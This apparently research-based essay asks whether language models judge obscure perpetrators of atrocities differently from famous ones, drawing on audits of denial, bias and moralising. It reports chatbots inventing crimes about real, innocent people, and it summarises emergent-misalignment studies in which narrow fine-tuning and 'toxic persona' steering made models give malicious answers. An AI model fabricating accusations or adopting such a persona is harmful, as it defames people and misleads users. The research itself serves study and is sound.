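Most of the other countries have too few events to support any conclusion. Iran has the highest failure rate, 52.7%, but that is 29 of 55 answers about a single event. Estonia (49.1%) has three events and Croatia (38.2%) has two. Some results from countries with few events also go against a fame gap. The United Kingdom and East Timor have two events each, and the models failed on 22.7% of answers about the United Kingdom but only 1.8% of those about East Timor, which is less well known.

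### When politics matters more than fame

How much people dispute an atrocity could affect a model's answers about it, independently of its fame. Propaganda could make the answers less reliable by adding false accounts to the training text, or more reliable by provoking people to write refutations.

Germany's failure rate may be low partly because Holocaust denial has been rebutted more than almost any other falsehood. Ortu and colleagues suggest that an actively contested history can leave explicit rebuttals in the training text. This could also explain the good results for the Holodomor, which Soviet and Russian officials have denied or played down for decades and which Ukrainian and Western historians have documented in response. In the audit of the Pravda network, chatbots likewise handled widely debunked stories better than ones that reputable media had ignored.

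The Cambodian case shows that political disputes over an atrocity can distort a model's judgments. Many of the wrong answers echoed Cambodian nationalists and opposition figures, who blame Vietnam for the Khmer Rouge or for the killings themselves. Others repeated the Khmer Rouge's own defence, that its leaders were patriots who made minor mistakes, or blamed a "bad faction" for the crimes. Training a model on more Khmer text of this kind would not improve its judgments.

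The experts' answer is sometimes open to dispute. Ulloa and colleagues asked whether Tutsi forces committed genocide against Hutu in eastern Zaire in 1996 and 1997, and expected a "no". Llama's answer in English described the nature of the atrocities as debated, and its answer in French was that they could be described as genocide. The researchers counted both answers as errors but conceded that they were "not inaccurate". According to a 2010 United Nations report, some of the attacks might amount to genocide if a court found the evidence proven. Llama's hedge therefore seems closer to a fair account of an unsettled legal question than to false balance.

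Swapping the countries in an otherwise identical story is a more direct way to detect political bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives an example in which one country recruits and abuses the other's children. When Azerbaijan was the aggressor and the children were Armenian, the answer discussed whether the acts could qualify as genocide. When the roles were reversed, the answer did not mention genocide. Neither country is obscure, so fame can hardly explain the difference. One pair of answers might differ by chance, but the example shows how easily auditors could mistake a political leaning for a fame gap if the obscure perpetrators they tested mostly came from one side of a conflict.

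### Moralising did not follow fame

Makhortykh and colleagues found that two of their three chatbots, Bard and Bing Chat, were particularly unlikely to moralise when answering general questions about the Holocaust. But when Bard answered questions in English about specific massacres of Poles, which are much less well known internationally, it added moralising statements more than 80% of the time. The results for these two chatbots are close to the opposite of what we would expect if models condemned famous crimes more readily than obscure ones.

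The type of question may explain part of this. The general questions included requests for the number of victims, which a chatbot can answer with a figure, while a question about a particular massacre invites a description, where adjectives such as "brutal" come more naturally. The comparison therefore doesn't show that obscurity makes chatbots moralise, but it is evidence against the idea that they moralise only about well-known crimes.

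Language had a stronger effect than fame. Bard moralised only a quarter as often when the same questions about massacres of Poles were in Russian. When asked about atrocities against Ukrainians, Bing Chat moralised in more than 60% of its answers in Ukrainian and in none of its answers in English. ChatGPT was steadier, moralising in 40% to 50% of answers on most subjects, but in English it moralised in every answer about atrocities against Ukrainians. Within a single topic, it often moralised in about half of its answers and not in the rest, for no obvious reason.

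The moral lessons also differed. ChatGPT sometimes stressed that most Ukrainians had not collaborated with the Nazis, and warned against blaming a whole nation for the actions of a few. Bard sometimes condemned Ukrainians who had collaborated. Counting moralising statements hides this difference, which could affect whether a reader comes away thinking mainly about the innocent or the guilty.

### Newer chatbots

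The newest models in the three audits are from 2025, and factual recall has improved greatly since then. The closest recent test, reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), concerns propaganda. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked popular chatbots and search engines questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia.

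The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The chatbots' results suggest that current chatbots would reject most of the denialist claims in the Ulloa study, at least in English. They are weaker evidence about sanitisation, because a false story gives a chatbot a specific claim to contradict. If a student asks who Friedrich Jeckeln was, there is no false claim to correct, and the answer can still leave out Rumbula.

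## How models describe named people, guilty and innocent

The audits in the previous section mostly covered events. No published study appears to have ranked individual perpetrators by fame and compared how models frame their crimes. The largest study of how models describe real people covers almost 4,000 of them, but it was designed to answer a different question.

### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

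Buyl and colleagues tested whether a model's judgments of political figures depend on who built it. They used 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe, Israel and the Gulf states. Each model answered in each of the six official UN languages it supported, which gave 77 model-language pairs and 307,307 answers.

The researchers first asked each model to describe a person, for example with "Tell me about Edward Snowden", without hinting that they were interested in moral judgments. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five answers from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted into scores from 0 to 1. Claude rated its own description of Snowden "neutral".

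They had also tried asking models to evaluate a person morally, but the models often refused. They were much more willing to rate a text that seemed to come from a stranger. The first question also resembles what a student might type, so the descriptions are probably close to what ordinary users get.

The ratings depended on both the model's origin and the language. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Some leaders of those countries were responsible for enormous numbers of deaths, so politics may affect how models judge even the most famous perpetrators. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, thinks the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter because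 so many people use these models (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

### Why the study cannot show a fame gap

The entry requirements described earlier limit the list to prominent people. Buyl and colleagues then removed the answers most useful for studying obscurity. They used GPT-4o to compare each description with the person's Wikipedia summary, and rejected it if the tested model had refused to answer or had clearly described somebody else. This removed 14.26% of the answers, including one in which the Chinese model Baichuan described Dmitry Pavlov as a Russian physiologist known for his work with dogs, apparently confusing him with Ivan Pavlov.

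The researchers also dropped a person from the data for a language if fewer than half of the models had a usable answer left, because the person "may have been too obscure in this language". This removed 6.12% of the person-language combinations. The screening and the exclusion of a few invalid ratings together removed about 16% of all answers.

This was sensible for a study of ideology, because a description of the wrong Pavlov can't be used to measure a model's view of the right one. But if a model described Friedrich Jeckeln as a physiologist, the screening would delete a serious failure to judge a perpetrator. The screening could also delete answers about famous wrongdoers. A content filter stopped Gemini from describing the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the researchers excluded that response as a refusal.

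The screening was strict only about identity. GPT-4o had to accept a description that "vaguely" matched, even if the dates and places were wrong. An answer that described Georges Ruggiu as a Belgian who worked for a Rwandan radio station would probably have passed even if it left out his conviction. Sanitised answers may therefore have remained in the data, and they wouldn't necessarily be identifiable from the ratings.

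The rating question contained the person's name, which may have affected the scores. A model that has learned a great deal about Himmler might rate a bland account of his career "negative" because of what it already associates with him. It would have to rate an equally bland account of an obscure commander mostly on the text, so Himmler would get the worse score.

The scores cannot capture differences beyond the top and bottom of the scale. All the models rated Nicholas Winton, who organised the rescue of Jewish children from Prague, "very positive", so the scores could not show whether some admired him more than others. Similarly, if a model rated two perpetrators "very negative" but named the crimes of only one, the scores would not show that difference.

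### Reanalysing the descriptions by fame

Buyl and colleagues have published all their data, so someone could look for a fame gap without querying a model again. The first step would be to identify everyone on the list whom a court or settled scholarship has found responsible for an atrocity. The researchers' 61 political tags would not identify these people, because the tags cover positions such as support for free markets, and the closest one to wrongdoing is involvement in corruption.

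The next step would be to add a measure of fame for each perpetrator, preferably the number of passages that mention the person and the crime together. A simple statistical model could then be

s = a + b ln(f) + g·c + error

Here s is the score for one description, f measures fame, c stands for the features of the case, such as the crime and the number of victims, and g is their effect. The term a is a separate baseline for each combination of model and language, which is necessary because some models are harsher than others overall. For example, Teuken, a small European model, tended to answer "very negative".

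If b is negative, models describe famous perpetrators more harshly than obscure ones whose crimes were similar. If b were −0.05, a person ten times as famous would score about 0.12 lower, almost half a step on the five-point scale.

Thousands of answers about a few dozen perpetrators would still be evidence about only a few dozen people. Their range of fame would also be narrow and would vary by occupation, because the popularity thresholds did. Activists and diplomats had no threshold, but few of them committed atrocities.

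The descriptions would be more useful than the scores. A reader could check whether each one mentions the crime, says who was responsible and hedges, ideally after removing the name. The rejected answers would be worth reading too, since they include cases where a model did not recognise a perpetrator or confused him with someone else. This first look would only cover models from late 2024, which are now far behind the best ones, but it would take little effort.

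### World leaders and role models

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, in English and in Mandarin, what they thought of the leaders of 197 countries. They adapted 39 questions from opinion polls, such as whether the model approved of a leader's handling of the economy, and rescaled the answers to run from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable).

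| Average over the eight models | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian leaders | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Democratic leaders | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The models rated democratic leaders more favorably in both languages, but the difference was smaller in Mandarin. Most scores were close to zero, so few models expressed strong approval or disapproval of either group. The researchers warn that the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta are harder to interpret because both models refused many of the questions.

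The same study asked models "Who is a {nationality} role model?" for 222 nationalities. In English, 38% of the people they named were political figures, and a second model classified 35.9% of those as authoritarian. In Mandarin, the shares were 45.3% and 42%. Grok 3 Beta named Alberto Fujimori, the former president of Peru, whom a Peruvian court convicted in 2009 over two massacres by an army death squad. Other models named Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad.

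Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think models often gave these answers because they treated "role model" as meaning someone historically important. When the researchers added a clear definition, the models named fewer authoritarian figures but still named some. Fame probably contributed too, since the ruler may be almost the only person from some countries whom foreigners have written much about. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2% of the political role models were authoritarian.

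Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, object that questions about leaders and role models measure a model's associations with political figures, not whether its answers promote authoritarianism. They gave 17 models psychological questionnaires and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political topics. All the models agreed with a substantial share of authoritarian statements in the questionnaires but endorsed such views much less often in the writing tasks. Einwiller and colleagues add that the writing tasks may have offered fewer opportunities to express a bias.

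The objection is weaker when we ask how models treat particular people, because associations with a name are then part of what we want to measure. But a one-line list of role models still shows little about how a model describes someone. Grok 3 Beta might have given a full account of the massacres if the researchers had asked it who Fujimori was. The 197 leaders in the study are more promising for a comparison by fame, since they include autocrats whom hardly anyone abroad could name. An autocrat has not necessarily committed an atrocity, though, and the researchers did not group the leaders by how well known they are.

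### What happens to tone when knowledge runs out

Models might describe poorly known perpetrators more positively, more neutrally or more harshly than famous ones, and there are reasonable arguments for each. The invented sentences below show how a model might describe Ruggiu in each case.

| Change in tone | Invented example |
|---|---|
| More positive | Georges Ruggiu was a committed social worker who devoted himself to Rwanda and found his voice on its most popular radio station. |
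| More neutral | Georges Ruggiu is a Belgian who worked for a Rwandan radio station in 1994. |
| Harsher | Georges Ruggiu was among the most bloodthirsty killers of the Rwandan genocide. |

The third sentence is as unreliable as the first, because Ruggiu incited killers but killed nobody himself.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect models to describe wrongdoers too favorably. The good things people write about someone tend to be more alike than the bad things. For example, a rich man's donations, gala appearances and support for the arts all suggest generosity, while his tax evasion, the conditions in his factories and his dubious political opinions have little in common. A model that learns from repetition might therefore learn the generosity more thoroughly, and its answers could obscure how much wrongdoing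 there was. Scholten and colleagues did not test this prediction on any wrongdoer.

The theory doesn't fit most perpetrators very well. Writers had little reason to produce many similar compliments about Jeckeln, and much of what they wrote about him concerns massacres, which closely resemble one another. The theory fits Albert Speer better, because many writers have described his architecture with admiration or at least interest.

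Experiments show that models make invented people too pleasant. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six open models create about a million fictional Americans for simulated surveys. They started from census data such as age, sex, race and state, and varied how much detail the models added. A program that scores the emotional tone of words rated the descriptions as more positive when the models wrote more of the text. The free-form descriptions often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and notably lacked words about hardship.

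This is a plausible model of how a chatbot fills in a biography when it has almost no facts. But Li and colleagues asked for descriptions of typical citizens, not of people who had organised a massacre. The pattern may not hold for those people, because words like "proud" and "community" don't usually follow a word like "genocide".

Newer models also judge motives more generously than people do. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) had models and people read about a whistleblower and rate his motives. When he reported the wrongdoing, four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, gave him higher ratings for concern for others than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points, and lower ratings for selfishness and competitiveness. Whistleblowing is usually admirable, so this generosity may not extend to criminals. If it does, models could describe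 a criminal's motives generously even when the crime is clear, for example by describing Ruggiu as a naive idealist whom his Rwandan friends misled.

*Good/Evil Reputation Judgment of Celebrities by LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Tsuchida, Yokoyama and Utsuro, 2025) reports the closest experiment. The researchers asked GPT-4o to classify 22 entertainers as "not particularly evil" or as having one of three grades of bad reputation: illegal conduct, legal but unethical conduct, or mere unpopularity. GPT-4o's answers matched the researchers' own labels for 14 of the 22 without outside information, and for 21 when the researchers gave it information from web pages.

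In all eight errors from memory, GPT-4o answered "not particularly evil" for people whose scandals became public after October 2023, when its training text ended. One was Justin Timberlake, whom police arrested for drunk driving in June 2024. The model recognised these people and had plenty of information about their careers but none about the scandals, so it treated them as blameless.

Obscurity did not cause these errors, the test did not allow the answer "I don't know", and the celebrities had done nothing comparable to mass murder. Still, the experiment separates learning about a person from learning about their wrongdoing, which is hard to do for perpetrators. The model had learned about the celebrities but could not have learned about the wrongdoing. A model that has learned that Ruggiu worked in radio, but has not learned or cannot recall what he broadcast, would probably make the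 same mistake.

The results from Tsuchida and colleagues also show that a model can misjudge someone because it lacks a fact, even if its values are unbiased. When given the web pages, the same model recognised the wrongdoing in all eight cases, although it put one person in a milder category than the researchers had.

Models may describe obscure wrongdoers more harshly than famous ones, because many obscure wrongdoers appear in print only because they committed a crime. A newspaper that names a village official at a genocide trial describes what he did and what sentence he received, and usually nothing about his personal life. If a model has learned anything about him, it is probably his crime and sentence. Himmler's biographers, by contrast, have written at length about his chicken farm, his health and his marriage, so an answer about him contains more morally irrelevant detail.

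Some evidence suggests that models judge strangers harshly when they know little about them besides possible misconduct. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave models moral dilemmas that people had written about themselves. All the models except Qwen3-235B blamed the writer more often than human judges did. Like obscure defendants, the writers were unknown to the models and described mainly by what they might have done wrong. But the dilemmas did not involve atrocities, and the models were given the whole story, so they did not need to recall anything.

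Llama's encyclopedia article about Jeckeln invented details but still clearly condemned him, which is slight evidence against a drift towards positive descriptions. The earlier finding that Bard moralised in most of its English answers about little-known massacres of Poles also fits the idea that a model can condemn wrongdoing even when it has little information about it.

All three outcomes may occur, depending on which facts a model recalls. If it recalls the career but not the crime, as GPT-4o did with the celebrities, the answer will probably be neutral or flattering. If it recalls the crime and little else, the answer will probably be harsh and may exaggerate the person's part in it. A description of Speer could be too lenient despite his fame, while one of a minor official known only from a trial could be too harsh. Ruggiu could be described either way, since his time as a social worker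 is also on record. An average over many obscure perpetrators could hide both errors, because they would cancel each other out.

### People whom chatbots falsely accused

If a model judges people guilty because crime is the most likely reason for their names to appear in print, it can judge innocent people guilty too. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. He has never been accused of any such crime. According to noyb, the Austrian privacy organisation that took up his case, the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

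Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly why ChatGPT produced this story. A likely explanation is that the question implied Holmen was worth describing, and news reports about otherwise unknown Norwegians are often about crimes or accidents. The 21-year prison sentence fits this explanation because it is the usual maximum fixed term in Norway, and so the obvious guess for a double murder. Predicting life imprisonment for a defendant at the Rwanda tribunal is the same kind of generic guess.

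Martin Bernklau had spent years reporting on court cases around Tübingen in Germany, so his name appeared in text about crimes. When he asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself in 2024, it described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler who preyed on widows. He had covered cases of these kinds.

Copilot could search the web, so it did not lack information. A court report names several people who did nothing wrong, including the judge, the lawyers, the witnesses and the journalist. Readers know from the layout that the name under the headline is the journalist's. A language model has to work out who did what from the text, and if it relies on which words appear close together, it may confuse the journalist with the accused. German newspapers usually withhold a defendant's full name to protect his privacy, which makes this confusion more likely.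 The journalist's name may then be the only complete one on the page, and it appears on hundreds of pages about different crimes.

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had an even closer connection to the crime that ChatGPT attributed to him. In 2023 he learned that it was describing him as having gone to prison for bribery. Hood was actually the employee who reported bribery at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, so ChatGPT had linked him to the right crime but reversed his role.

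Shared names cause another kind of false accusation. Microsoft's Bing combined information about Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace educator and air force veteran, with information about Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after Google's AI summary wrongly called him a sex offender. He said the information came from reports about another man with the same surname. A model could make the same error with the Bizimungus of Rwanda.

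Models are less likely to invent accusations against famous people, because they have many true statements to draw on, but it still happens. In October 2025 the American senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's small model Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her and dated it to an election campaign that never took place. Gemma had been asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, and a question that suggests a crime can lead a weak model to invent one.

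These cases came to light because the victims or people around them happened to see the answers. They don't show how often chatbots accuse innocent people, and most involve models that developers have since replaced. But they show that a model may condemn a guilty person without knowing what that person did, so a test also needs innocent people whose names appear in reports of the same crimes.

### What the complaints and lawsuits achieved

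Few of the people in these cases have won anything in court, and some never got a ruling on whether the chatbot had defamed them.

| Person | False claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Prison for bribery | Threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023, later dropped the matter |
| Jeffery Battle | Confused with a convicted man | Sued Microsoft in 2023; a judge sent the case to private arbitration in October 2024 |
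| Martin Bernklau | Child abuse and fraud | Prosecutors declined to act in 2024; he also complained to data protection officials |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Murder of his sons | noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 |
| Mark Walters | Embezzlement | Lost against OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck | Taking part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled with Meta in August 2025 |

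Starbuck, an American conservative activist, also sued Google in October 2025 over false claims, including claims of sexual assault. The case was still before a Delaware court at the end of the year. As of late 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

The most informative ruling concerned Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT's summary included a claim that the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group, though the suit did not mention him. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because he found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the claim as fact. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, had the real document and soon established that the claim was false.

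This reasoning depends heavily on the reader. A student who asks about a little-known Rwandan broadcaster has seen the same general warning but probably doesn't have the judgment at hand to check the answer. The warning applies equally to every sentence in the answer, so it doesn't help the student find the false one.

Complaints can lead a developer to correct or block answers about a particular person. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it could search the web, but worried that the model might still contain the false information. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood's. This block keeps ChatGPT from repeating the false story about him, but it also prevents it from answering questions about anyone else named Brian Hood.

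The law gives developers much less reason to correct errors about perpetrators. In most countries nobody can bring a defamation claim on behalf of someone as long dead as Jeckeln. Ruggiu could in principle object if a chatbot said he had killed people with a machete, but because he was convicted of inciting genocide, he would have trouble convincing a court that the mistake had damaged his reputation. Survivors and historians have an interest in an accurate account of what he did, but defamation law gives them no claim.

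## Does safety tuning teach a general rule or a set of familiar cases?

Developers use safety tuning partly to stop chatbots from praising mass murderers or excusing their crimes. The tuning might work less well for Friedrich Jeckeln than for Adolf Hitler, even if the model can recall what both men did. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. Safety examples and tests cluster on well-known cases, such as Hitler and the Holocaust.
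2. A model trained on clustered cases learns their surface features, such as particular names and phrases, and not the moral rule behind them.
3. Obscure wrongdoers lack those features.
4. So the protection weakens for obscure wrongdoers.

The claim about clustering is probably true, but the claim about surface features is at best half true. Whether obscure wrongdoers lack those features depends a lot on what the user types.

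### What the safety tests cover

Developers have not published their training examples, so only they can count how many concern Hitler. Outside evaluations are easier to inspect, and some of the largest come from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. ADL's *Generating Hate* (March 2025) tested how far versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama agreed with 86 statements. It collected 8,600 answers from each model and scored them from 1 to 4, with 4 as the least biased.

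Five of the six categories of statements concerned Jews, Israel or the Holocaust, and the sixth contained other conspiracy theories for comparison. That choice suits ADL's purpose, but a developer who relied on the test could not learn from it how its model treats the genocides in Cambodia or Rwanda, or an obscure perpetrator such as Georges Ruggiu.

The models did best on the Holocaust category, where most averaged 3.8 or 3.9 and Llama averaged 3.3. This fits the idea that safety work concentrates on the Holocaust, but the researchers had expected high scores anyway, because many of these questions tested factual knowledge and fewer asked for an opinion. The averages also leave out refusals, which made up 26% of Llama's answers across the whole test and 1% of Gemini's.

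One pair of statements suggests that models can fail even on familiar cases. All four models rejected the claim that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. When the statement blamed "the Jews" instead, every model except GPT showed significant bias. The belief that Jews secretly cause disasters is among the oldest and most discussed antisemitic ideas, so a model that had learned only the familiar cases should have handled this one well.

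ADL's next study, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), was larger. Researchers held more than 25,000 conversations with six models between August and October 2025, on 37 sub-categories of antisemitic and extremist content. Morgan Clark, an ADL research director, told Adler in *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism* that these include Holocaust denial, the claim that Jews are obsessed with money, and the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged record of a supposed Jewish plot.

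The models refuted Holocaust denial and other traditional antisemitic claims better than anti-Zionist claims, and they struggled most with extremist material. Safety training concentrated on familiar cases would produce this order, but so would pretraining alone, because rebuttals of Holocaust denial are far more common than answers to newer extremist slogans. People also disagree more about which statements about Zionism are hateful, so some of the lower scores may reflect disagreement with the ADL's standard.

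Clark also said that many developers already train their models on antisemitism, and that most of those ADL had contacted were very interested in its test prompts. If a developer added these prompts to its training data, its model would probably do better on the next index even if its answers about other atrocities had not improved. An auditor's choice of cases can therefore make the clustering worse.

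### Signs of narrow learning

A model that had learned a moral rule would not change its answer because of a morally irrelevant detail. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) found that GPT-3.5 changed its answers for such details quite often. They opened each conversation with a short biography of an invented user and then made a request that the model sometimes refused, for a total of more than 225,000 requests.

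| Request | Refused for conservative users | Refused for liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Argue a conservative position | 44% | 76% |
| Argue a liberal position | 68% | 40% |

Even the user's favourite American football team affected the model's refusals. The more conservative a team's real supporters were, the more closely the model's refusals to an invented fan resembled its refusals to a conservative user (correlation 0.42). Fans of some teams, such as the Los Angeles Chargers, got more refusals on every type of request.

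The researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and accepted for others, so the experiment exaggerates how often such details matter. The model is also long obsolete, and the details concerned the person asking, not the person asked about. But familiar cases can't easily explain the football result, because developers are unlikely to have trained the model to treat Chargers fans differently. It had generalised, though in a way no developer would have chosen. A model might similarly respond to an unfamiliar name based on whatever it associates with the person's nationality or job.

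Newer models also changed their moral reactions when the same question came in another language. In March 2026, ADL's *Lost in Translation* tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 on eight prompts about the Iran war and antisemitism, in English and in Persian. All four models were less willing to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. When asked whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope in English, but in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and rarely mentioned antisemitism.

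The researchers distinguish gaps in knowledge, as when answers treated the war as hypothetical, from gaps in interpretation, as when answers failed to recognise the slur. They argue that a model that can explain something in English almost certainly has the knowledge to explain it in Persian. If so, the Persian answers show a model failing to apply a judgment it can make. The argument about obscure wrongdoers predicts the same failure with obscure names.

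The researchers compared the answers by close reading and did not score them individually. They read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker checked a sample of 20. They report 800 answers in total, but the design they describe would give 640 (four models, eight prompts, two languages and ten repeats).

They attribute the gap more to pretraining than to safety tuning. "Jewlike" is a common insult in Persian, and Persian writers have produced far less text that explains and rejects antisemitism than English writers have. A model trained on Persian text would use the word as Persian speakers do. Few people write about Jeckeln, but nearly all of them describe him as a murderer. Obscurity alone might therefore harm a model's judgment less than the Persian results suggest, at least for perpetrators with few defenders.

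More generally, safety-tuned models have often behaved worse when the language, format or context of a request differed from what their developers had prepared them for. In ADL's 2026 index, models did best on survey questions and worst when summarising a document. Some summaries included arguments for hateful theories without any sign that the theories were harmful. Unlike survey questions, requests for summaries and plain questions about Jeckeln don't call for a verdict.

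### Training on written principles

A written principle can cover people whom no training example mentions. For example, a rule against treating genocide denial as respectable applies to every genocide, so training a model on that rule should in principle teach it something broader than training it on corrected answers about Himmler.

Developers still have to train the model to apply the rule to particular questions, and if most of these concern famous atrocities, the clustering returns. They can use a model to write questions on a wide range of subjects, but a model asked for a list of war criminals would probably start with the famous ones.

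A model also can't apply a principle unless it recognises that the case falls under it. If the model recalls only that Ruggiu worked in radio, a rule against excusing incitement to genocide won't affect its answer about him.

Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, and Claude got the highest overall score in ADL's 2026 index, 80 out of 100. This is weak evidence that principles generalise well, because Claude differs from its competitors in many other ways and the published descriptions of the index mention no obscure perpetrators. Clark suggested that Anthropic's attention to safety might have helped, but she said the research doesn't explain why some models did better than others. No developer appears to have published a comparison of how training on principles changes answers about famous and little-known wrongdoers.

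### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence that models learn more than surface features comes from experiments that made their behaviour worse. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples, in this case about 6,000 requests for computer code with answers that had security holes. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

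Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), summarizing the work, reports that neither caused the broad change. Insecure code therefore had different effects depending on whether there was an innocent reason for it. A model that learned only the surface features of the code should have reacted in much the same way with or without that reason.

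In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers in the same fields did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

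To find out why, they compared the model's internal features before and after the training, using a sparse autoencoder, the tool other researchers used to find signals for familiar names. The feature that mattered most was most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made those answers less common.

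Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Bad advice about cars is easier to predict if the speaker is a bad character, so training on it makes the model more likely to imitate that character, including the character's other behaviour.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report a replication in four smaller open models that found a similar effect. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another model grade the answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, with the range across the three subjects.

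| Model | After good advice | After harmful advice | After strengthening one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 25–35% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–0.4% | 17–28% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–0.4% | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0–0.4% | 21–27% | 16% |

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that narrow training can teach only narrow lessons. If 5,400 bad answers about medicine can change a model's general behavior, then examples about Himmler could plausibly strengthen a decent character who would condemn Jeckeln for the same reasons. But the broad effect was incomplete, since most answers from the harmfully trained models were still not misaligned. A character strengthened by safety tuning might likewise appear in most answers but not all.

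Training on good behaviour in one area can also improve behaviour in others. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on fewer than 200 correct answers. Secure code removed almost all of the misalignment, and correct health advice left only 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. If safety tuning works the same way, examples about Himmler would improve answers about all perpetrators, but would improve answers about Himmler most. This would be a fame gap, though a smaller one than the four-step argument suggests.

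The misaligned GPT-4o had already gone through OpenAI's safety tuning, so the correct answers may have restored behaviour it had learned earlier, which is easier than teaching that behaviour for the first time.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for the origin of the harmful characters, looking for text that activated the relevant features. They found many stories about villains and domination. Training on 1,000 or fewer of these pages, tidied up and paired with suitable questions, hardly made the models misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Training on new questions and answers that another model wrote from the same pages raised the rate to as much as 10.8%, with few incoherent answers. They can't say whether the format or the machine-written style caused the increase.

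One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the role of assistant. On that view, adding histories of the Rumbula massacre to a model's training text would help it recall what Jeckeln did, but might barely change how it talks about him when it answers as an assistant.

Neither team compared answers about famous and obscure perpetrators. Their test prompts mainly asked for advice and opinions. For example, one asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticised the standard test as unrealistic and sensitive to the grader's cut-off scores.

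### How models rate acts without names

A model whose moral judgment depended on famous names should do badly on acts described without them. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) had models rate such acts from −10 (morally wrong) to +10 (morally virtuous). They started with 17 acts described in the first person, ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medicine to desperate patients. They wrote four versions of each, with progressively more grammatical mistakes, for a total of 68 sentences.

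The ratings of three open models correlated closely with those of human volunteers, at 0.91, 0.97 and 0.98. Bad grammar made almost no difference to the models' ratings. High correlations are not hard to reach here, because the 17 acts include very good and very bad ones, and the models were instructed to give a moral rating. Even so, the models could clearly identify an act as wrong without information about who had done it.

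The researchers also looked for moral value inside the models. They took 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones, recorded the internal activity that each sentence produced, and subtracted one average from the other:

m = average(good) − average(bad)

The result, m, is a direction in the model's internal space. A new sentence's position along it is the inner product x · m, where x is the activity the sentence produces. The researchers computed this position for 464 scenarios from earlier psychological studies and found that it correlated with people's moral ratings. The models therefore have something like a general scale of right and wrong, and 96 examples were enough to find it. The experiment doesn't show whether they acquired it during pretraining or safety tuning.

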